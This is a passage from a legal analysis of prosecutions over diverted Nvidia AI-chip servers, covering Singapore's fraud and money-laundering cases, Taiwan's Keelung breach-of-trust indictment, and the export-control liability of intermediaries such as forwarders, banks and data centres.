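| Li Ming | Alleged controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 2 others |
| Three Aperia companies | — | 8 of fraud between them |
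| Luxuriate Your Life | — | 2 of fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi, chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | 41 of money laundering |

Li's two other charges are for helping someone access another company's bank account without authority and for helping a director neglect his duties. AsiaOne reports that six companies are before the courts, including Superphi and NJ Global Financial.

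The investigation may not be over. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in November that it had also investigated Huang Le, formerly one of the people who controlled Megaspeed, over possible offences in Singapore. She is not among the five people charged.

### Why a lie to Dell can be a crime by itself

The fraud charges are brought under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which covers false representations connected with contracts for goods or services. Prosecutors have to prove that the buyer dishonestly or fraudulently made a false statement to the supplier. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine or both. A company can only be fined.

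Prosecutors in Singapore do not have to prove that anyone broke an American rule to bring a fraud case. Suppose a company in Singapore tells Dell that it will keep 20 servers for its own use, when it has already agreed to sell them to another Singaporean company. The servers never leave the country, and nobody needs a licence from BIS. But the company has lied to Dell about the end user, and if it did so to get servers that Dell would otherwise have refused to sell, that could be fraud.

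To prove fraud, prosecutors need the buyer's emails, order forms and end-user statements, and proof that the buyer meant to pass the servers on, but not the servers themselves, a measurement of the chips' performance or a witness from a data centre in China. In April 2026 it was still unclear whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026). That uncertainty would seriously weaken a charge of illegal export to China, but would matter much less for a charge of lying to Dell.

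Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that Singapore's authorities think the servers most likely contained items under US export controls. That would help explain why the suppliers asked about the end user and why a buyer might have lied.

The Penal Code's definition of "fraudulently" includes deceiving someone to gain an advantage, so even if a dealer paid the suppliers full price, prosecutors can argue that obtaining scarce, restricted servers was the advantage. Suppliers also have an interest in knowing their customers, because BIS can penalise them for an unlicensed export even if they were deceived. The Edge Singapore notes that prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of any wrongdoing.

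The offence also suits Singapore's place in the chip trade, because many buyers have a billing office there but take delivery elsewhere. Nvidia billed 22% of its sales in one quarter to Singapore, Tan reports, but the government told parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered there made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. If a buyer who takes delivery elsewhere lies about the end user, Singapore's customs officers have no shipment to inspect, but prosecutors may still have a false statement sent from an office there.

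### The defence

Wei and the three Aperia companies will contest every charge. Their lawyers at WongPartnership want the authorities to consider "regulatory flux" and point out that the transactions involved rules in several countries (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

US rules on AI chips changed repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, and a buyer could honestly have been confused about whether a sale needed a licence. Those changes are less likely to have confused a company about whether it planned to keep its own servers. The argument that a company was confused would be stronger if the suppliers' forms were unclear about who counts as the end user. A cloud company that owns servers and rents them out might call itself the end user, while an export lawyer might say the end user is the customer who runs programs on them. The charges against Shi weaken this argument for the 917 servers because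 they describe sales by Aperia International, not rentals.

The defence lawyers could also argue that nobody was deceived if a supplier's sales staff knew that Aperia resold servers. AsiaOne reported that Singaporean investigators have sought information about Super Micro from abroad. The case was still in pre-trial conferences in August 2026.

### The money and the house

Singapore's main money-laundering law is the Corruption, Drug Trafficking and Other Serious Crimes (Confiscation of Benefits) Act. It punishes people who acquire the benefits of a crime or convert them into other property. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both.

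The police say that only part of the money in each charge came from crime:

| Defendant | Property | Total | Alleged benefits of crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | Money in personal accounts | S$1.2 million | S$1 million |
| Woon | Money in personal accounts | S$1.2 million | S$1 million |
| Wei | Money in personal accounts | S$5.8 million | S$3.2 million |
| Wei | House | S$55 million | S$38 million |

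The house, worth about US$43 million, is a "good class bungalow", Singapore's term for the largest category of detached home. Wei allegedly bought it between July and October 2024, while the alleged fraud was going on. Police have issued a prohibition of disposal order, which bars its sale until the courts have dealt with the case. They have also seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

The order prevents Wei from selling the house and moving the money abroad while the case is pending, but it does not guarantee that the state will get the house. Prosecutors first have to prove the fraud, because without it the S$38 million is just income from selling computers. They then have to trace the money. If they succeed, the court can order Wei to give up what he gained from the crime.

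Shi's charges apply the same law differently, treating the servers as the alleged benefits of crime. Prosecutors say Aperia International obtained the servers by fraud, so the companies that bought them from Aperia were acquiring criminal property. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes Shi's alleged offence as consenting to money laundering by the two companies. He faces one charge for each transaction.

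This lets prosecutors charge someone who never spoke to Dell, Super Micro or Asus. They also do not have to show that Shi knew for certain about the fraud, since the police allege that he had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the servers came from it. The 41 purchases make it hard for him to claim he thought Aperia kept its servers. But a customer does not normally know what a dealer has promised its supplier, and Shi could argue that he thought Aperia was an ordinary reseller.

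### Singapore's export and customs offences

Singapore's export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, requires a permit to export goods on a government list, or unlisted goods that the exporter knows or suspects are for weapons of mass destruction. The Act also covers transshipment and some goods in transit.

| Offence | Longest prison term | Highest fine for an individual |
|---|---|---|
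| Fraud by false representation | 20 years | No fixed limit |
| Money laundering | 10 years | S$500,000 |
| Exporting strategic goods without a permit, first offence | 2 years | S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is more |
| False customs declaration, Customs Act | 1 year | S$10,000 or the duty and tax at stake, whichever is more |

For a shipment worth S$50 million, the strategic goods law would allow a fine of S$150 million. But prosecutors would have to show that the servers were on Singapore's control list or had a weapons use. That list has traditionally followed international agreements, which do not contain the American threshold for AI chips. Some AI servers may fall under an older heading for fast computers, as in Malaysia, but proving that takes technical evidence about each model.

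The customs offences depend on what the exporter told Singapore's officials. In February 2025 Singapore Customs was investigating possible breaches of the Customs Act and of the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act, which governs trade permits and declarations. Police have not since announced a charge under either law. The customs papers may have been correct, since a dealer could falsely tell Dell that it was keeping the servers and then truthfully tell customs that it was sending them to Malaysia.

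Tan See Leng, then the second minister for trade, told parliament in 2025 that Singapore would use its own laws to act against companies that used dishonest practices to evade export controls they were subject to. Fraud law is the obvious one to use.

### The Keelung case

Taiwan's first crackdown on chip smuggling became public in May 2026. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung asked a court to detain three people over forged documents for Super Micro servers, according to Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026). The case began with a drugs investigation, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* (2026).

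*輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (王, 2026) reports that investigators searched Super Micro's Taiwan offices, the distributor Albatron and the data-centre company Chief Telecom in late June. In July they searched the home and office of an Nvidia manager. Seven people were in detention by the end of the month, according to TechNews' *內鬼抓到了！涉嫌走私輝達高階 AI 晶片至中國，輝達經理羈押禁見* (2026). Prosecutors filed the indictment on 24 August.

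The servers contained Nvidia's B300 chips, which are more powerful than the H200. According to prosecutors cited in Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), buyers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist, document the end user and agree not to resell. For orders above about eight servers, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro also had to inspect the site.

The Taiwanese company Flying Tiger Technology allegedly got onto the whitelist in February 2025 and found a resale buyer in July. It then ordered 130 servers. False end-user documents stated that the machines would stay in a rented server facility in Taiwan, according to Taipei Times (2026).

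The site belonged to Chief Telecom, and prosecutors say the defendants knew it had too little power and bandwidth for 130 servers. A B300 server with eight chips draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so the order would have needed almost two megawatts, not counting cooling. BIS wants sellers to look for this kind of mismatch, and an honest site inspection should have found it. Instead, an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang allegedly told his superiors that the checks were complete.

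The servers came in three deliveries:

| Delivery | Servers | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2 and 64 | 50 went to China through Indonesia and 16 directly |
| Third | 64 | 8 went to China through Japan and Hong Kong, and authorities stopped 56 in Taiwan |
| Total | 130 | 74 reached China |

Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities in the papers for the last 56 servers, which were supposed to go to a company in Japan. The export check worked this time, although the same group had allegedly got 74 servers past it before. The 56 were still in Taiwan in August, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

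News reports give the number of defendants as eight or nine. According to the prosecutors' statement, they charged eight people over the exports and a ninth, surnamed Ho, only in a related case about money taken from Albatron. The eight are Chang, two sales managers at Super Micro, Albatron's chief executive, a project manager at Chief Telecom, the head of a customs broker, the head of a trading company and the president of Flying Tiger, surnamed Chen. Prosecutors had not indicted the man said to be in charge of Flying Tiger, who is also surnamed Chen and is a fugitive.

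### Breach of trust and forgery

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic high-tech commodities", and anyone who sends them to a restricted area without one can go to prison for up to five years. But China has traditionally counted as a restricted area only for certain goods, chiefly chip-making equipment. For other listed goods, exporting without a permit usually leads to an administrative fine or a suspension of trading rights. 何 (2026) writes in *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰* that exporting these servers from Taiwan to China is not directly illegal in Taiwan, though US law still applies. The brief news report cites no statute, but its claim is consistent with the charges, none of which comes from the Foreign Trade Act.

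Prosecutors charged the eight with breach of trust and forgery under the Criminal Code. A person commits breach of trust by violating a duty to manage another's affairs, for gain or to do harm, and thereby damaging the other's property or interests. The Nvidia and Super Micro employees owed their employers this duty. The customs broker and the trader did not, but Taiwanese law lets a court convict outsiders who knowingly take part in an insider's breach, and the court may reduce their sentences.

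Damage is the difficult element to prove because Nvidia and Super Micro presumably received full payment for their products. Prosecutors say in their statement that the defendants increased the companies' compliance costs and hurt Taiwan's international image. Only the compliance costs are a loss to the employers, and a defence lawyer might call them small or hypothetical. Prosecutors could answer that the law also protects interests other than money, such as a manufacturer's control over who receives its products and its standing with US regulators.

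Forgery under Taiwanese law includes two acts. Making a document in somebody else's name carries up to five years in prison, and knowingly writing something false in a genuine business document carries up to three. A made-up lease with another company's seal would be the first kind. An end-user statement that Flying Tiger signed in its own name, with a false address for the servers, looks more like the second. In either case, the document must be capable of harming the public or another person, but prosecutors don't have to prove that harm occurred.

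The heaviest sentence could come from the related case, in which prosecutors accuse Albatron's chief executive, one of the Super Micro managers and Ho of using false invoices to take about NT$39 million (US$1.2 million) from Albatron. Because Albatron is publicly traded, prosecutors charged the three with aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act. That charge carries three to ten years in prison, twice the maximum for sending the 74 restricted servers to China.

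### The Nvidia manager

Prosecutors call Chang the key figure in the release of the servers. 王 (2026), in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, reports that he allegedly hid from Nvidia that Flying Tiger was short of money and that the payments came from a Chinese company. If the email about the completed checks is authentic, it is probably the strongest evidence against him. The court would still have to decide whether he knew that nobody had carried out a proper inspection or whether he had relied on what a colleague told him.

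Prosecutors want the five-year maximum for Chang and three others. They say Chang played down his role and tried to shift the blame. They asked for leniency for Ho and for Albatron's chief executive, who both confessed and cooperated. The judges can impose different sentences. If Taiwan's parliament raised the maximum now, the increase would not apply to these defendants, because the Criminal Code does not allow harsher laws to apply retroactively.

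Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. Supermicro (2026) said in May that it had worked closely with Taiwanese officials to prevent the diversion, and in August it attributed the arrests of two former employees to its cooperation. In November, 三立新聞網's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員* (2026) cited foreign media reports that Nvidia had privately approached Taiwanese officials about the case. The Keelung prosecutors said they knew nothing about the approach.

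### The two approaches compared

| | Singapore | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged victims | Dell, Super Micro and Asus | Nvidia and Super Micro, and Albatron in the related case |
| Core of the case | Buyers lied to suppliers | Employees helped buyers get round their employers' checks |
| What prosecutors must prove | A false statement and dishonest or fraudulent intent | A breach of duty that damaged the employer, or a false document that could cause harm |
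| Longest prison term for the main offences | 20 years | 5 years |
| Companies charged | Six | None |
| Assets within reach | S$56 million restrained or seized | 56 servers stopped in Taiwan |

US law treats a false end-user statement as an offence against the government, but Singapore and Taiwan treat private companies as the victims. Suppliers are therefore important witnesses, and they may have to show a court how their checks worked and who approved the sale. Some will be reluctant because BIS or American prosecutors could use the same evidence against them.

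Singapore's law would probably cover most of the conduct alleged in the Keelung case. Flying Tiger allegedly told Super Micro that the servers would stay in Taiwan after arranging to resell them. Prosecutors say Aperia did something similar. Each such statement could carry up to 20 years in prison in Singapore, four times the maximum in Taiwan.

The Aperia case would be harder to prosecute in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not accused any Dell, Super Micro or Asus employee of helping Aperia, and without an insider there is no breach of trust. Taiwan's ordinary fraud offence, which has a five-year maximum, is aimed at people who cheat others out of property, and it would be difficult to show that a supplier paid in full was a victim. That would leave charges over the false documents, for which the maximum may be only three years if the buyer signed them in its own name.

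Taiwan has moved faster than Singapore. Its prosecutors took about three months from the first detentions to an indictment, whereas Singapore charged its first companies 16 months after its first individuals. One reason may be that Taiwanese law normally limits detention during an investigation to four months, so prosecutors must charge detained suspects or release them. Singapore's investigators used the extra time to trace the money, and the S$38 million allegedly spent on the house did not appear in the charges until July 2026. In the Keelung case, prosecutors say more than US$21.2 million in illicit proceeds went to the fugitive Chen.

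## What brokers, forwarders, banks and data centres can be held liable for

The Keelung prosecutors charged the heads of a customs broker and a trading company alongside employees of Nvidia and Super Micro. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security could pursue people in those positions without showing that an insider had betrayed an employer, because everyone who takes part in a transaction in controlled goods must comply with the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under *Part 758*, the EAR's rules on export clearance, hiring an agent does not by itself relieve anyone of that duty.

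An intermediary's liability depends largely on which part of the deal it sees.

| Intermediary | What it usually sees | What can make it liable | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor | The supplier's questions and its own customer | False end-user statement, unlicensed re-export | Its customer deceived it and nothing looked suspicious |
| Broker | Buyer and seller, but perhaps never the goods | Causing or aiding a violation, conspiracy | It introduced the parties and did not know their plans |
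| Freight forwarder | Invoice, weight, collection and delivery addresses | False filing, aiding an unlicensed export | It reasonably relied on the exporter's information |
| Customs agent | The papers behind the declaration | False declaration | The customer's papers were consistent |
| Bank | Payer, payee and amount | Financing goods it knows are involved in a violation | It knew nothing about the goods |
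| Data-centre operator | Customers, contracts and usage | Supplying computing power that needs a licence | It checked who owned the customer, and the customer lied |

### General Prohibition Ten

The tenth of the EAR's ten general prohibitions matters most to intermediaries. It bars anyone from dealing with goods subject to the EAR if they know that a violation involving those goods has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. Being aware of a high probability of a violation counts as knowledge. The forbidden acts include buying, selling, financing, storing and concealing the goods, and the ban covers foreigners as well as Americans, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2024). No licence exception applies, according to a passage of the EAR quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss.

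An honest company can risk a violation once it learns that goods it holds were obtained illegally. Suppose a warehouse has stored ten H200 servers for a month when the police tell it that the buyer lied to get them. It did nothing wrong during that month, but it now risks a violation whether it keeps storing the servers or returns them to the customer. Its safest course is to tell BIS and ask for instructions before moving them.

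An intermediary that has no knowledge of a violation does not break General Prohibition Ten. BIS can still charge it with aiding an unlicensed export, because the rule against aiding does not explicitly require knowledge. In 2018 FedEx agreed to pay $500,000 over 53 alleged violations of this kind, which involved aircraft parts and microscope equipment for parties on the Entity List. FedEx sued the Commerce Department a year later, arguing that nobody can aid a violation unknowingly and that a carrier cannot police the contents of millions of packages a day.

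FedEx lost *FedEx v. Department of Commerce* (2022) in the federal appeals court in Washington. ECRA leaves little room for ordinary judicial review, so the court considered only whether BIS had clearly exceeded its powers, not whether the policy was wise.

### Distributors and brokers

A distributor resells servers, so it is often the company that needs a licence for the re-export. The invoice for an exported AI server must give its ECCN along with the destination control statement, so a distributor that has received one can hardly claim it thought it was buying ordinary computers. If its own customer deceived it, that is a good defence to a charge that requires knowledge, but it does not excuse an unlicensed re-export in a civil case.

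A broker brings buyer and seller together for a commission and may never own the servers or sign an export filing. Unlike the American rules on arms exports, the EAR do not require brokers to register, so BIS may not know that a broker took part. Investigators then have to rely on messages and payments. A broker that only passed on a customer's name has a much better defence than one that also arranged the delivery address or helped write the end-user statement.

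### Freight forwarders and customs agents

A forwarder arranges transport and often files the Electronic Export Information for the exporter. Whoever files it must do so from within the United States and is responsible for its "truth, accuracy, and completeness", except for information that the filer can show it reasonably relied on others to provide. An exporter that delegates the filing is still responsible for each entry, as is its agent, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Freight forwarder guidance and best practices*.

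A forwarder cannot rely on papers that contradict each other. BIS expects it to question any discrepancy between the commercial invoice and the exporter's written instructions, and to ask for a missing ECCN or licence. If the invoice for a server lists 4A090 but the instructions list "computer parts, no licence required", a forwarder that copies the instructions into the filing will struggle to show that its reliance was reasonable. It has a much stronger case if both documents list an office server, because it is not expected to open the machine and identify the chips.

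The forwarder takes on more responsibility in a routed export, in which the foreign buyer arranges the transport. The American seller normally remains the exporter and has to work out whether the sale needs a licence. But the buyer can take over that task in writing, and its American forwarder then becomes the exporter under the EAR. If the distributor in Singapore does this, the forwarder in Los Angeles has to obtain the licence for the server. On request, the manufacturer must give the forwarder the server's ECCN or enough technical data to classify it. The manufacturer must also pass on anything it knows that would affect whether a licence is needed.

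Unlike most other intermediaries, carriers have a duty to report violations. A carrier that discovers a violation involving cargo in its possession must immediately notify BIS's enforcement office and whoever is physically holding the cargo. The definition of a carrier covers anyone in charge of the aircraft or vehicle, in the United States or abroad, so it may include a forwarder that drives servers to the airport in its own truck. A carrier may not deliver licensed goods to a country that the licence does not cover, except for reasons beyond its control, such as a storm or a strike. If it has to unload AI servers in a country to which exporting them requires a licence, it must keep them off the local market, and the exporter has ten days to report to BIS.

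Forwarders generally have to keep records for five years. Failing to do so can itself be a violation, and it can make reasonable reliance harder to prove. In 2009 DHL agreed to pay $9.4 million over shipments to Iran, Sudan and Syria, and the allegations included poor record-keeping.

A customs agent that files a US export declaration has the same duties as a forwarder that files one. An agent in Malaysia files under Malaysian law, so a false description in its declaration is not a false US filing. General Prohibition Ten still applies if the agent knows that the servers left the United States illegally or are about to go on to China without a licence.

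### A request to change the consignee

Suppose a forwarder in Los Angeles, hired by the manufacturer, is holding ten H200 servers worth about $2.7 million. BIS has licensed their export to a Malaysian data centre through a distributor in Singapore. The day before the flight, the distributor asks the forwarder to repack the servers in plain boxes and to name a trading company in Bangkok on the papers instead of the data centre.

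The repacking may have an innocent reason, such as a damaged crate. The new consignee is a bigger problem because the filing and the air waybill must agree with the licence, which does not mention Bangkok. The request also comes from the buyer, but the forwarder is supposed to follow the manufacturer's instructions. The forwarder should therefore stop the shipment and ask the manufacturer whether BIS has approved the change.

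| What the forwarder does | Its likely position |
|---|---|
| Gets written confirmation and a replacement licence from the manufacturer, keeps both, and later learns that the licence was forged | Strong defence over the filing. BIS could still allege aiding, but has little reason to seek a large fine. |
| Gets the same confirmation by telephone and keeps no record | Weaker defence, because it has to prove what the manufacturer said and should have asked for the licence |
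| Asks nobody and files the new name under the old licence | False filing and aiding an unlicensed export. BIS can argue that it deliberately ignored the conflict and so had knowledge. |
| Asks, hears that the real customer wants to stay off the papers, and ships anyway | Strong evidence of knowledge, and so a breach of General Prohibition Ten. Prosecutors could charge a crime if it knew the export was illegal. |
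| Agrees with the distributor to hide a buyer in China | Conspiracy, smuggling and a criminal violation of ECRA |
| Refuses, holds the servers and tells the manufacturer and BIS | Probably no violation |

Asking a question in writing helps the forwarder only if the forwarder waits for a satisfactory answer. If it emails to ask who the Bangkok company is, gets no reply, and issues the air waybill an hour later, its file gives prosecutors evidence that it saw the problem and went ahead.

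In the first case, the forwarder did not know about the forgery when it shipped the servers. If it learns of the forgery after the flight, it must correct the filing and must not arrange any further transport for the servers.

A forwarder can be fined far more than it earns from a shipment. The legal maximum for one violation is twice the value of the goods, so a forwarder that charged $10,000 to ship $2.7 million worth of goods could be fined $5.4 million. If BIS discovers the violation on its own and considers it less serious, the base penalty could still reach $2.7 million before any reduction. This risk gives forwarders a good reason to turn down doubtful orders, though one that expects never to be caught may consider only its fee.

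### Banks

In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) published guidance on how banks can avoid breaking General Prohibition Ten. The law firm Paul Weiss believes this was the first time BIS had formally indicated that it might take action against banks directly.

BIS accepts that a bank usually knows less about the goods than the exporter does, and it does not expect banks to examine every payment for warning signs before it goes through. For cross-border payments that probably relate to exports, it recommends immediately checking names and addresses against lists of parties under denial orders, certain military-intelligence users and only some of the companies on the Entity List. A bank can therefore follow the guidance and still process a payment for a company on the Entity List.

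Banks should also review payments afterwards. BIS singles out four warning signs:

- a customer that refuses to give details of the end user, the end use or its owners
- a name that matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list
- a company at the same address as a listed party, or at an address that BIS considers a high diversion risk
- a last-minute change that moves a payment from a country of concern to another country or company.

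Suppose a bank handles a $2.7 million payment for servers on Monday, and on Thursday its staff notice that the payer shares an office with a company on the Entity List. Monday's payment was probably not a violation, because the bank did not know this at the time. If the payer cannot explain the shared office and the bank handles another of its payments on Friday, BIS can argue that the bank had knowledge.

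A bank can normally rely on what its customer says about export compliance unless it has reason to think the statement is false. It can also ask for a copy of the licence. BIS will not confirm to a bank that a licence exists, but a bank that has the application number can track the application online.

A bank can also gain knowledge of a violation after it files a suspicious activity report, if BIS tells it enough to establish that a violation has happened. The bank then has to stop financing those goods and may have to drop the customer.

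### Data-centre operators

An operator's main duty used to be to keep its chips where it had promised. Under the November 2026 rule, it may also need a licence because of who uses them. The rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners.

Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 500 H200s to a company with a Chinese parent. At about 15,800 TPP each, the chips total 7.9 million, which is below the rule's threshold of 12 million for such customers. If the customer asks for 300 more, the total would be about 12.6 million, and the operator needs a licence before it agrees. It would also need one if the customer rented 400 chips at each of two sites linked to work as one. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computers that serve these customers from the rest.

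An operator can be liable even if the American-controlled chips were built into a foreign-made server, but its liability depends on what it knew. If the customer used forged company records to hide its parent, an operator that checked them carefully can argue that it did not know who the parent was. An operator that never asked who owned the customer has a weaker defence, because it skipped checks that the rule requires and may have deliberately avoided finding out.

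The rule also covers indirect access. If the Malaysian operator rents 800 chips to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents them to a Chinese laboratory, the operator has to look beyond its direct customer, but it is unclear how far. The operator can see how many chips the Singaporean company uses and ask who its customers are, but may have no right to inspect its contracts with them.

### Actions against intermediaries over AI chips

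The first intermediaries known to have been convicted over AI chips are Hsu and his company Hao Global in Texas, and Sun, the broker in the Super Micro case. All three pleaded guilty. No court is known to have decided the charges against the traders in El Monte and Singapore or the customs broker in Keelung.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). The government can list a company without proving a violation in court. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

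BIS does not appear to have penalised any bank, or any American forwarder or customs agent, over AI chips. The logistics firm that allegedly repacked the Super Micro servers is not a defendant. It may have been deceived, or prosecutors may lack evidence of what it knew.

### How far Nvidia must look beyond its buyers

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell to distributors or cloud companies, which may sell to somebody else. Oreskovic reports that on 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that diversion was hard for the company to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". In May 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) compares that remark with his later admission that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's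 chips in them.

The law partly supports Huang. BIS guidance has long allowed a seller to rely on its customer's statements if nothing looks suspicious. The company that re-exports a server without a licence commits the violation, and Nvidia is not responsible for every later sale just because it made the chip.

Geraghty (2026) argues in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* that US rules already required Nvidia to question its customers, verify their answers and refuse suspicious sales. This is right for sales with warning signs, but it overstates the general duty before November 2026, when BIS introduced its due-diligence requirement for chip exporters. Geraghty also focuses more on Nvidia's own customers than on the companies they sell to.

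Other critics doubt that Nvidia adequately checked even the buyers it could see. US officials have reportedly found gaps in its checks, according to Dent. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Treasury Secretary questions whether Nvidia knowingly sold AI GPUs* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned whether Nvidia had knowingly sold to shell companies and said it was important that "anyone at the company there be held accountable". If Nvidia dealt with a shell company directly, the problem would lie with its own buyer rather than a customer three steps away.

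Caro blames Nvidia's business model, which let it sell to everyone without knowing where its chips ended up. The gap between Nvidia's billing and its deliveries in Singapore shows the company knew that an invoice address was a poor guide to a chip's location, though the gap is not evidence of smuggling.

Nvidia has sometimes checked further down the supply chain, as it did with its whitelist and site inspections in Taiwan. In the Keelung case, those checks allegedly failed because an Nvidia manager falsely reported that they were complete, not because the buyer was too remote. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees that the company had blocked several planned Super Micro deals after looking into who would buy the servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026), which draws partly on CNBC's reporting.

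Huang and Teter gave different dates for when Nvidia cut off Megaspeed. Huang testified that it did so in June 2025, after Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Teter put the block in October 2025. A customer's refusal to let a supplier inspect its equipment is a serious warning sign, so if Nvidia kept supplying Megaspeed for four months after that, Nvidia would find it harder to argue that it lacked knowledge. It is unclear whether it did, and the two men may have been describing different steps.

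In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or planned to. This denial is narrower than the legal test, since a seller can have knowledge without believing that diversion is certain. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that Nvidia had created a chief compliance officer role and a board committee on export controls.

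Nvidia cannot uncover every false end user by itself, because it has no power to search a warehouse or read bank records. But a thousand servers need a building, a power supply and someone to pay for them, and Nvidia can ask about all three before it supplies the chips. It therefore has a much stronger excuse for missing a false end user when a dealer resells a few servers than when a new cloud company places a large order.

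Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of taking part in the Super Micro scheme. At the hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those records could show which warning signs Nvidia's staff saw and whether they asked about them before the chips left.

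## Why intermediaries abroad are hard to reach

A Senate committee can demand Nvidia's records because Nvidia is an American company, but it has no such power over Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company for which the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent servers to China. Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, keeps servers in rented data-centre space. Officials in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia have all looked into Megaspeed, but as of 9 December 2026 none appeared to have charged it.

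### Three governments and one company

Most of the US dates below come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, which The Business Times reported in *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). The Singaporean dates come from the Ministry of Home Affairs statement *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

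| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department starts investigating Megaspeed |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs start their own investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS checks the company in Singapore, and police there interview its chief executive, Huang Le. |
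| February 2026 | Singapore finds too little evidence to charge Huang Le over the declarations and lets her leave |
| 13 November 2026 | Malaysia's trade ministry announces that it is checking for re-exports |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS announces that it is adding Megaspeed to the Entity List |
| 8 December 2026 | Megaspeed appears in a US indictment for the first time |

The joint statement supports Jensen Huang's testimony that Nvidia cut Megaspeed off in June 2025, not the October date that Nvidia's general counsel gave.

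In the indictment, Megaspeed is an alleged buyer, not a defendant. The US attorney in Manhattan said its customers included some "with ties to the Chinese military", Oreskovic reports. The new defendant, Shao, heads an unnamed Chinese electronics company that works with Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

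### Getting a defendant into court

A Singaporean company can break US export law in Malaysia, where American agents cannot arrest anyone. The Supreme Court held in *Crosby v. United States* (1993) that a federal criminal trial cannot begin without the defendant, so prosecutors can keep the charges against Shao and Chang open for years but cannot try either man until he is in the United States.

Singapore also has trouble reaching people abroad. Its police are still investigating Megaspeed and six people other than Huang Le, and none of the six has been in the country since the investigation began.

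BIS can win a civil case against a company that does not answer the charges, because the judge then accepts the facts as BIS alleges them. Collecting the fine is harder, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. A $5 million fine on a Kuala Lumpur trading company with no American assets would probably go unpaid.

### Extradition

In extradition, one government surrenders a suspect to another. Extradition usually requires a treaty, a criminal charge, and conduct that is a crime in both countries (dual criminality).

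| Where the suspect is | Position for a US request |
|---|---|
| Mainland China | No treaty, and Chinese law forbids surrendering Chinese citizens |
| Hong Kong | The United States suspended its agreement in 2020 |
| Taiwan | No treaty, and Taiwanese law forbids surrendering its own citizens in almost all cases |
| Singapore | A 1931 treaty with a list of offences, inherited from British rule |
| Malaysia | A treaty in force since 1997, for crimes that carry more than a year in prison in both countries |

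If Shao is in China, as US officials believe, he is safe from extradition while he stays there, but he could be arrested if he travels. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in 2018 and sent him to the United States, where a jury convicted him of trying to steal aircraft-engine secrets.

Singapore's police took the passport of Huang Le, who also uses the name Alice Huang, on 24 June 2025. They returned it on 26 February 2026, and she left the same day. American prosecutors had not publicly charged her by then and still have not, so there was no known case for which Singapore could have extradited her. Police gave her a stern warning for knowingly making inaccurate statements that played down her role in Megaspeed, and barred her from returning. That warning appears to be the only penalty so far for a false statement in the Megaspeed investigations.

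Dual criminality is a particular problem in export cases because few countries punish a breach of American licensing rules. Prosecutors can sometimes avoid this problem by charging the lie instead. In *United States v. Meng* (2020), a Canadian judge considered a US request for Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei executive accused of misleading the bank HSBC about business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that Canada had no matching sanctions, but the judge held that the core of the allegation was fraud, which is also a crime in Canada. Meng was never extradited. After almost three years, she reached an agreement with American prosecutors and went home.

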